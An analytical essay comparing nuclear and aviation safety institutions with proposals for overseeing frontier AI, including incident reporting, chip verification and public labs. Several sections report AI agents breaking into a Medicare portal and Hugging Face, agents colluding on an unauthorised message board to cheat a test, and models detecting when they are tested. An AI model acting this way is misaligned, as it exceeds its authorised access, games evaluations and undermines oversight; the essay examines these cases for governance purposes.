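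*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO from the inside, takes its title from the mutual dependence that made the system work. After Three Mile Island, every company believed that another bad accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. US law strengthened this dependence by making every reactor's owner contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any plant, today up to about $160 million per reactor. A badly run plant therefore threatened the other companies, and their chief executives had good reason to complain about it.

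Rees also found limits to peer pressure. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years without getting the changes it wanted. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO pressed the owner's board, and the top managers left. Rees thought INPO needed the NRC behind it, because a company that ignored its peers knew it might have to deal with the government next.

### Did the plants become safer?

In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, by the industry's own count, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Frequent shutdowns mean that equipment is failing or people are making mistakes, even when the safety systems that trigger them work as intended. Reactors also became more productive, generating about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

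Rees's evidence shows how INPO changed managers' behaviour, but not how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the system to compare them with. Over the same years, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience and better equipment, and some troubled plants closed.

Meltdowns are too rare to show whether American power reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. The reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before that accident, and have run for more than 4,000 since without another of its kind. But one accident in 500 reactor-years is weak evidence about the original risk, so the apparent improvement may not be real. If the true risk had been one in 10,000 reactor-years all along, Three Mile Island would have been bad luck, and we should expect the decades since to have passed without another such accident.

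In a near miss in 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving about a centimetre of steel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither the NRC's resident inspectors nor INPO's visiting teams had caught it. The NRC had also let the company put off an inspection for several weeks. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced that decision.

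Profit has been less of an obstacle to nuclear safety than many people feared. Around 2000, companies that sold power in competitive markets bought about half of America's reactors from regulated utilities. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not. She found no sign that safety got worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing while most of its costs continue, so its owner loses money from the kind of failure that inspectors worry about. Where owners bear such losses, the argument that profit conflicts with safety is weaker. It is less clear that an AI company would bear them, because its accidents may mostly harm strangers.

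### Who wants a nuclear-style agency for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI has been the most persistent advocate of an IAEA for AI. He and two colleagues suggested one in 2023, and he did so again at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). In June he and Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. By July he was describing a US-led forum, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A forum led by one country would be quite unlike the IAEA, which answers to a board of many countries, and would invite the complaint that the Soviet Union made in 1946.

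Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants something closer to INPO. His model is FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and which polices them under government supervision. In his July essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that nobody knows what the race will lead to and that testing has to adapt as quickly as the models do. Companies would fund the body and give it their models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight*. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling a model. If the body found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown.

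Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, as Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis has since stepped back from running DeepMind day to day and is using the time to promote the idea, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). Amodei prefers a model from aviation, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

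In October, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for an international body with a narrower job, which would be to standardise the methods that keep AI systems contained during testing and to record every failure. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that the signatories want companies to report each containment failure to the body, and want the details eventually made public. This resembles INPO's exchange of lessons more than the IAEA's inspections, although INPO keeps most of what it learns within the industry. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would also regulate testing and the release of models.

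On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing frontier AI. In nuclear safety, licensing is the NRC's role rather than the IAEA's. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio also wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and share their incident reports, and that Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. It also reports that Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological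 weapons, along with ways for governments to verify what frontier models can do.

The governments disagreed more than the guests did. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom and said the world must now regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, wanted a single set of global standards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador warned against technology blocs and called for open-source models. Russia's representative said that each country should choose its own controls, as Shang Xuqian and Tan Jingjing (2026) reported in Chinese for Xinhua.

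Two months later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. He asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Accountability partly explains people's trust in technologies, but nuclear energy is an odd example. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, largely because so many of its citizens never trusted them.

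### Is there anything to count?

Most of the scholars in Hatz's review who discuss an IAEA for AI stress the idea's limits. They doubt that inspectors could track software as they track uranium, or that an international agency could keep up with the technology. They also point to the role of private companies, the lack of agreement about the danger and the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show why a nuclear method won't work for AI. This reasonably justifies studying the analogy, but it doesn't support modelling an AI agency on the IAEA.

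Advanced chips are the best candidate for AI's equivalent of uranium. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He would let countries import the best chips only if the new agency had certified their rules. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

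*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40% of that, so 16 of them would manage about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴. But unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the computing needed for a given ability could shrink quickly. If better methods cut it by two-thirds every year, then after two years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 200 days.

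Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because inspectors can't seal or weigh an idea. The comparison with the IAEA also fails most clearly here, since the agency has to find stolen material but doesn't have to restrict physicists' research.

Trained models are also hard to account for. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Sastry et al., whom Hatz cites, add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Baker, also in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on chips and began developing the methods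 early. Counting chips could probably reveal a giant undeclared training run, but it could do little about a stolen model or one that anyone can download.

### Accidents, agreement and speed

Nuclear accidents are hard to hide. In April 1986 a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had acknowledged the accident. AI accidents leave no comparable evidence for other countries to detect. The world learned about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face because the company disclosed it, and Australia's prime minister announced only on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. The October letter's demand for compulsory reports is sensible because without them an incident agency would hear mostly about the accidents that companies chose to disclose.

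These incidents helped bring about the Council's meeting and the scientists' letter, so perhaps AI won't need an accident like Three Mile Island. But the damage at Hugging Face was minimal, whereas in 1979 the public could see the cooling towers on television and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

There is also little agreement about how dangerous AI is. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what an atomic bomb does, but the worst danger from AI is a forecast. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Even agreement about the danger wouldn't be enough, as the Baruch Plan's failure shows, because governments also have to believe that a particular deal leaves them better off.

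A narrow deal may be easier to reach. The Center on International Cooperation describes an arrangement on AI incidents that the United States and China reached while Washington was rejecting global governance. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) expected the United States to accept voluntary cooperation but oppose formal institutions. According to Hatz's review, Ding found that nuclear rivals could share simple safety measures fairly easily, but that complex ones required close technical contact and considerable trust. Joint inspection of a frontier model would require more of both than a telephone line for reporting a runaway agent.

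Speed is a bigger obstacle. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and after discovering Iraq's secret programme, its members took six years to approve stronger inspections. An American reactor gets a licence for 40 years, and its inspectors can spend a whole career on a few designs. AI models can beat a new test almost as soon as it is ready, as Britain's institute found with Zero Energy. An agency that had to negotiate each new test among dozens of governments would always be examining outdated models. It could leave the tests to national institutes and handle only matters that change more slowly, such as chip records and the definition of an incident.

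### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

INPO worked partly because its members had little reason to keep safety lessons from one another. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an engineer who spent two weeks inspecting a rival would learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would need either permanent inspectors who didn't work for any of the companies or strict limits on what inspectors from rival companies could see.

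Yet the companies share an interest in preventing a catastrophe, because one caused by any of them could bring severe restrictions on all of them. Their leaders' enthusiasm for Hassabis's plan suggests they know this. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported in September that companies had privately discussed creating a joint safety body. Lawmakers could strengthen the shared interest, as they did for nuclear power, by making every frontier company contribute to compensation when one of them causes a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI would then each have a financial reason to worry about the other's containment.

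The members would also have to include every company that could cause the disaster. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* raises the question of why China would pay attention to an American standards body. Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models, and a disaster involving one of them would probably bring new restrictions on American companies too.

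A voluntary AI safety body in the United States would have no regulator to enforce its findings. When Peach Bottom's managers ignored their peers, the NRC closed the plant. A frontier company that ignored Hassabis's reviewers would at first risk little more than embarrassment. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes government oversight as part of the design, and FINRA can expel a broker from the business because federal law backs it. Congress would have to give the AI body similar backing, preferably before any company refuses to wait for a review.

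## What aviation safety bodies show

Aviation is a good test of whether public bodies can make a private industry safe without building anything themselves. Boeing and Airbus sell airliners for profit, airlines fly them for profit, and several public bodies with different powers watch over both. Amodei's proposed agency to block AI releases would copy one of those bodies. The argument for having several goes like this:

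1. A manufacturer knows its product best, but has reasons to play down faults.
2. A regulator that has approved the product has reasons to play them down too.
3. A body that neither sells nor approves aircraft can criticise both.
4. People admit mistakes more readily to someone who can't punish them.
5. Separate bodies will therefore find more faults than one body would.
6. Manufacturers will fix those faults if a regulator can ground the product.

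### Four public functions

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before passengers can fly in it. It also approves the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline and the pilots. The manufacturer must show that the design meets each rule, and does most of the analysis and testing itself. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophic combination of failures must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

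A failure that happens once in a billion flight hours would occur about once in 67 years across a fleet of 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Test flights can't confirm a rate that low, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the records of individual parts and how those parts depend on one another.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone, ground an aircraft or change a rule. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because its investigators often have to criticise the Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of that department. Courts may not use the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers, airlines and unions help gather the facts, but the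 NTSB excludes their lawyers and writes the analysis itself.

A third function, confidential reporting, grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

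The FAA started a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years can't use it.

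The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets common standards and audits how well governments enforce them. It cannot ground an airline, but governments can act on its findings. After ICAO publicly flagged serious problems with Thailand's regulator in 2015, the United States barred Thai airlines from starting new routes there. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. Unlike the IAEA, which mostly depends on the Security Council to punish violations, ICAO can rely on pressure from any country that foreign airlines want to fly to.

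### How much safer flying became

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculated that passengers' worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, or about 7% a year. In the countries with the worst records, however, the recent risk was more than 30 times as high as in those with the best. Nearly all of these countries belong to ICAO, so common standards evidently don't produce equal safety.

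Each public body's contribution is harder to determine. NASA receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. The volume suggests that pilots trust the system, but it doesn't measure safety, because a rise in reports may mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. The NTSB has made more than 15,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport since 1967. By its own count, recipients have acted favourably on more than 80% of them, though some took many years.

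The other recommendations can matter a lot. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that helicopters had come close to airliners 15,214 times near the same airport in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not acted on it. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) quotes an Army report that found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management".

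An investigator with no regulatory power, such as the NTSB, can speak freely but may wait a long time for others to act on its recommendations. Since 2008 the NTSB had wanted airliners to carry equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, but the FAA never required it. Congress took up the proposal with the rest of the 50 recommendations the NTSB made after a collision in January 2025. The two chambers passed competing bills, and in July 2026 the head of the NTSB was still urging them to agree, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. In November, almost 22 months after the collision, they agreed to require the equipment on civilian aircraft but had not settled the rules for military ones, according to Funk (2026) in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

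Voluntary cooperation can be quicker. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of American officials, airlines, manufacturers and unions, began work in the late 1990s after a White House commission called for an 80% cut in fatal accidents within ten years. The team sorted past crashes by cause, estimated how many each remedy would have prevented, and asked members to adopt the most promising remedies. It reports that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

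At the worldwide rate of 7% a year, the risk would have fallen by a little over half in that time. The team may well have caused some of the difference, but a few crashes can change the American figures for a decade. In February 2009, just after the period ended, an airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people.

Engineers deserve much of the credit for the longer trend. Jet engines fail far less often than the piston engines they replaced, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Some of the best improvements needed both a company and a regulator. Don Bateman, an engineer at a private firm, developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The FAA made it compulsory on large airliners after the TWA crash, so careful airlines no longer bore a cost that their rivals could avoid.

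Airlines also lose money when their planes crash, through lost bookings and higher insurance premiums. US airlines' accident rate kept falling after Congress let them compete on price in 1978. But Nancy Rose found in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that less profitable US airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents the following year. This suggests financial trouble may be more dangerous than the profit motive itself. A crash mainly harms the airline's own crew and customers, whereas an AI accident may mostly harm strangers.

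### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each crash began with a false reading from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Based on that reading, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as if it were too high.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed the way the aircraft handled at steep angles. The software used only one sensor at a time, even though the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, so it didn't class such a malfunction as catastrophic, and the ban on single failures didn't apply. Late in development, Boeing also gave MCAS about four times as much control over the tail.

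The FAA has never had enough staff to check every part of a design, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do the checking on its behalf. Fewer than 50 FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 people in this role at Boeing. According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to them, and eventually 79 of 91. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

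According to a 2020 House committee report, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

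The FAA also misjudged the danger after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with a malfunction and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

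The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. MCAS now compares both sensors and can't keep pushing the nose down, and pilots train in a simulator for a malfunction. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that lets the FAA approve or reject the people who check designs on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with them. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, which gives it a strong incentive to avoid another such failure, but that loss came only after the passengers had died.

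In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also found the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight ineffective.

The MAX is a serious counterexample to the claim that certification by itself keeps companies honest. It weakens the case for separate bodies less, because certification failed where the separation between regulator and company had weakened, and bodies outside the FAA noticed the problems. Indonesian investigators published the design flaws, the NTSB criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots, and foreign regulators acted before the FAA did. Amodei proposes AI evaluators who work inside a company but answer to someone outside it. They would be more independent than Boeing's checkers, whom Boeing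 paid.

### The Medicare breach under aviation rules

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal at Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

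Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to work out who knew what, and when:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address that receives security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
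- On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed that the weakness was real.
- It took until 19 September for the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute to hear of it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been affected. In *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, Kobie (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell Australia.

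A US airline must immediately notify the NTSB, which staffs a response centre around the clock, after an accident or certain serious incidents. If a similar rule had applied to OpenAI, Australia would have heard by 12 August at the latest, 29 days before the email arrived. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to require companies to monitor their agents as they run, much as aviation regulators require flight recorders.

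Under ICAO's rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and operated the aircraft may send representatives. Under similar rules, Australia would probably have led the investigation of the breach, with American officials taking part and OpenAI's engineers advising them. The breach's location is less obvious than a crash's, since the agent may have been running on a computer in another country. An AI treaty would have to specify whether the country where the harm occurred or the country where the computer was located leads the investigation.

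Australian investigators would have aimed to issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year. The FAA's counterpart for AI could then have ordered OpenAI to change how it contains its agents, and an Australian regulator could have barred the agents until OpenAI complied. Instead, OpenAI reviewed its own agent, and Services Australia investigated and secured its own portal. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. It released the emails on 23 November because a senator had asked for them.

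A confidential reporting system might have helped too. An OpenAI engineer who saw the breach in the logs could have told a body like NASA without going through the company's managers. The dismissal of Korbak, who said that OpenAI objected to the way he communicated with METR, shows why an engineer might want confidentiality. It would be harder to provide than in aviation, though, because thousands of pilots could have made a given mistake, while a report that an agent had broken into an Australian health portal could come from only a few teams at one company.

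### Who set the terms at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked outsiders to investigate. Two employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

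OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) calls this an excellent precedent. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where its report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The report is detailed and embarrassing for the company. It describes about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

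OpenAI still decided what the investigation would cover. It defined the incident as the week of 7–13 July, although agents had been using such message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded questions that an air crash investigator would regard as central: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned fixes were adequate. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that report came out on the same day as theirs.

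In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in a letter that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit. The letter also cited nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found afterwards as a sign that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. The restrictions don't discredit METR and Greenblatt's independent evidence about the agents' behaviour that week, but they leave the public relying mostly on OpenAI's word about whether it has fixed the problem.

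| Task | Aviation | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report it | Operator, immediately | OpenAI, after 83 days | OpenAI, later the same month |
| Investigate | Independent public board | OpenAI and Australian agencies | OpenAI; METR and Redwood on agreed terms |
| Publish | The board | The prime minister, then parliament | OpenAI; METR and Redwood |
| Order a fix | Regulator | No AI regulator to do it | No AI regulator to do it |

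The NTSB relies on the companies' engineers to explain complicated aircraft, so it isn't perfectly independent of them either. RAND warned in a 1999 study that this created conflicts of interest. But Boeing can't confine the board to one week of evidence or rule out questions about its repairs.

METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The logs would give investigators a record to work from, but as long as companies decide how serious each incident is, they can avoid an outside inquiry by calling it minor.

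### David Robinson's comparison

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its framework for dangerous capabilities. He resigned, and in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic he argued that OpenAI lacked the kind of protection that nuclear plants and aviation rely on. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*) and proposed "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" as the remedy (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

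Robinson attributes the summer's accidents to the speed and flexibility with which people at OpenAI work. He calls them smart and hard-working but thinks no company can rely on people never making mistakes. He is therefore criticising how the company is organised, not its employees' motives, and aviation experience supports this criticism well. Pilots still make plenty of errors, but fewer of those errors are fatal because a second pilot, a warning device or an air traffic controller often catches them.

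OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The same week, it shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its own safety tests. This resembles an airline grounding its own aircraft, and it counts in the company's favour. But another company, or OpenAI in a harder year, could decide differently.

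Robinson also supplied a good objection to his own comparison. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he thinks the industry has failed even to define alignment, and that he worries about models that can tell when people are testing them. The FAA can define what it requires of a wing and bend one until it breaks, and the wing can't detect the test and change how it behaves. AI has no settled equivalent of an airworthiness test, so a certificate for a frontier model might show little more than that it had passed the tests available at the time.

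Like AI, aviation began without good tests. The US government started licensing aircraft in 1926, long before engineers understood metal fatigue. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised it until it split. Fatigue tests became much stricter as a result. This history supports investigating AI accidents now and using the results to design better tests, but it is a poor reason to wait until the tests improve. People could learn from each plane crash and make later flights safer, whereas the people most worried about AI fear an accident that nobody survives.

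AI also changes much faster than aircraft. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new airliner, whereas companies release new frontier models every few months. A regulator could instead certify company practices that change more slowly, such as how a company isolates agents during tests, who can stop a run and how long it keeps logs. The FAA already approves airlines' maintenance and training in a similar way. The AI regulator would still need to examine each major new model closely, since the 737 MAX shows how a company can present an important change as a small one.

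A grounding order works because aircraft are easy to count. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, 387 were in service, each with a registration number. Aviation-style oversight would suit closed AI models much better than open-weight ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, while nobody can count or recall the copies of an open-weight model.

These objections apply only weakly to accident investigation and confidential reporting. An investigator doesn't need a definition of safe AI to find out why an agent left its test environment, and the answer is useful even if the company has since replaced the model. In November 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

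The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 partly on the model of the NTSB, lacked the powers and independence that such a body would need. It wrote a blunt report concluding that better security could have prevented a Chinese break-in at Microsoft. But its members were part-time, several worked for technology companies, and it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were still investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks.

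## Whether a public body can keep up with the companies

Air crash investigators don't have to build airliners, but some of the proposed AI institutions would have to build something close to a frontier model. The main practical objection to them is that a public body will fall behind. In steps:

1. A public body can protect people from frontier AI only if it has AI of similar ability.
2. AI of that ability takes about as much money, and as many chips and skilled people, as the frontier companies have.
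3. Governments won't supply these before the companies have moved on.
4. A public body will therefore be too far behind to be much use.

Accident investigators don't need a frontier model of their own, so the argument that a public body can't keep up with the companies fails for them. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in needed OpenAI's records and enough knowledge of language models to understand those records.

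Testers need frontier models, but only to examine them. A dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the UK institute's simulated network, cost roughly $2,000. The hard part was building the network, which took skilled work. Testers therefore have to compete with the companies for staff but hardly at all for chips.

It is harder to say whether a guardian lab could keep up. It may need AI about as capable as the agents it has to stop, but it could avoid most of the cost by adapting a model someone else has trained. It could also do some useful work, such as fixing weaknesses in hospital software, with a model somewhat behind the frontier.

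A public body that builds general AI has no such shortcut, because its users will compare its models with the companies' models. It has to match the companies at what they spend most on, and it can't do that unless governments pay far more than any has promised so far.

### Two and a half hours of spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The higher figure averages about $84 million an hour. The table shows how long the four companies would take to spend as much as the budgets of some public projects, with euros converted at about $1.15. The last row is Baldi's proposed public AI "telescope" for university scientists, which he expects to cost more than $100 billion over time.

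| Public project | Budget | Equivalent company spending |
|---|---|---|
| US testing institute, 2026 | About $10 million | 7 minutes |
| Canadian and German commitment to LawZero | About $215 million | 2½ hours |
| Proposed European laboratory, first three years | €30–35 billion | 17–20 days |
| Baldi's AI telescope | Over $100 billion | 7 weeks |

The European laboratory's average annual budget over its three years would be less than 2% of what the four companies are spending in 2026. The companies also raise their spending plans faster than governments usually revise a budget. Between January and July, the four raised their forecasts for the year by about $80 billion, roughly twice what the laboratory would cost in total.

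Safety research costs far less than these figures suggest. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and networks, most of which will serve customers for several years, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. A laboratory with no customers would not need this extra capacity. The four companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, though both rent computing from some of them.

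If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including a generous allowance for computing, LawZero's $215 million would pay for 50 researchers for a little over four years. That is a respectable laboratory by the field's standards, and it could do a great deal of work on small models or on models others had trained. But the sum looks tiny again if the safety method itself has to run at frontier scale, as Scientist AI may have to.

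### The laboratory that ARIA cancelled

In 2025 Britain came close to founding a small public-interest laboratory. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, was running a £59 million programme to make advanced AI provably safe to use. The plan was to keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and use it only to produce narrower systems, such as one for running an energy network. Each would come with a mathematical guarantee that it was safe for its particular job. Powerful AI would reach the outside world only through this "gatekeeper".

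In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* offered £18 million to a single non-profit to build the machine-learning side of the system. Companies and universities could not host the work, but either could set up a separate non-profit with its own board, whose sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere and explain how they would make the non-profit structure as hard as possible to change. Proposals could include up to 10 pages on the science and up to 40 on the organisation.

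ARIA never chose a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published by ARIA on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that many of the abilities the laboratory was supposed to develop would arrive "soon by default". When he told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed.

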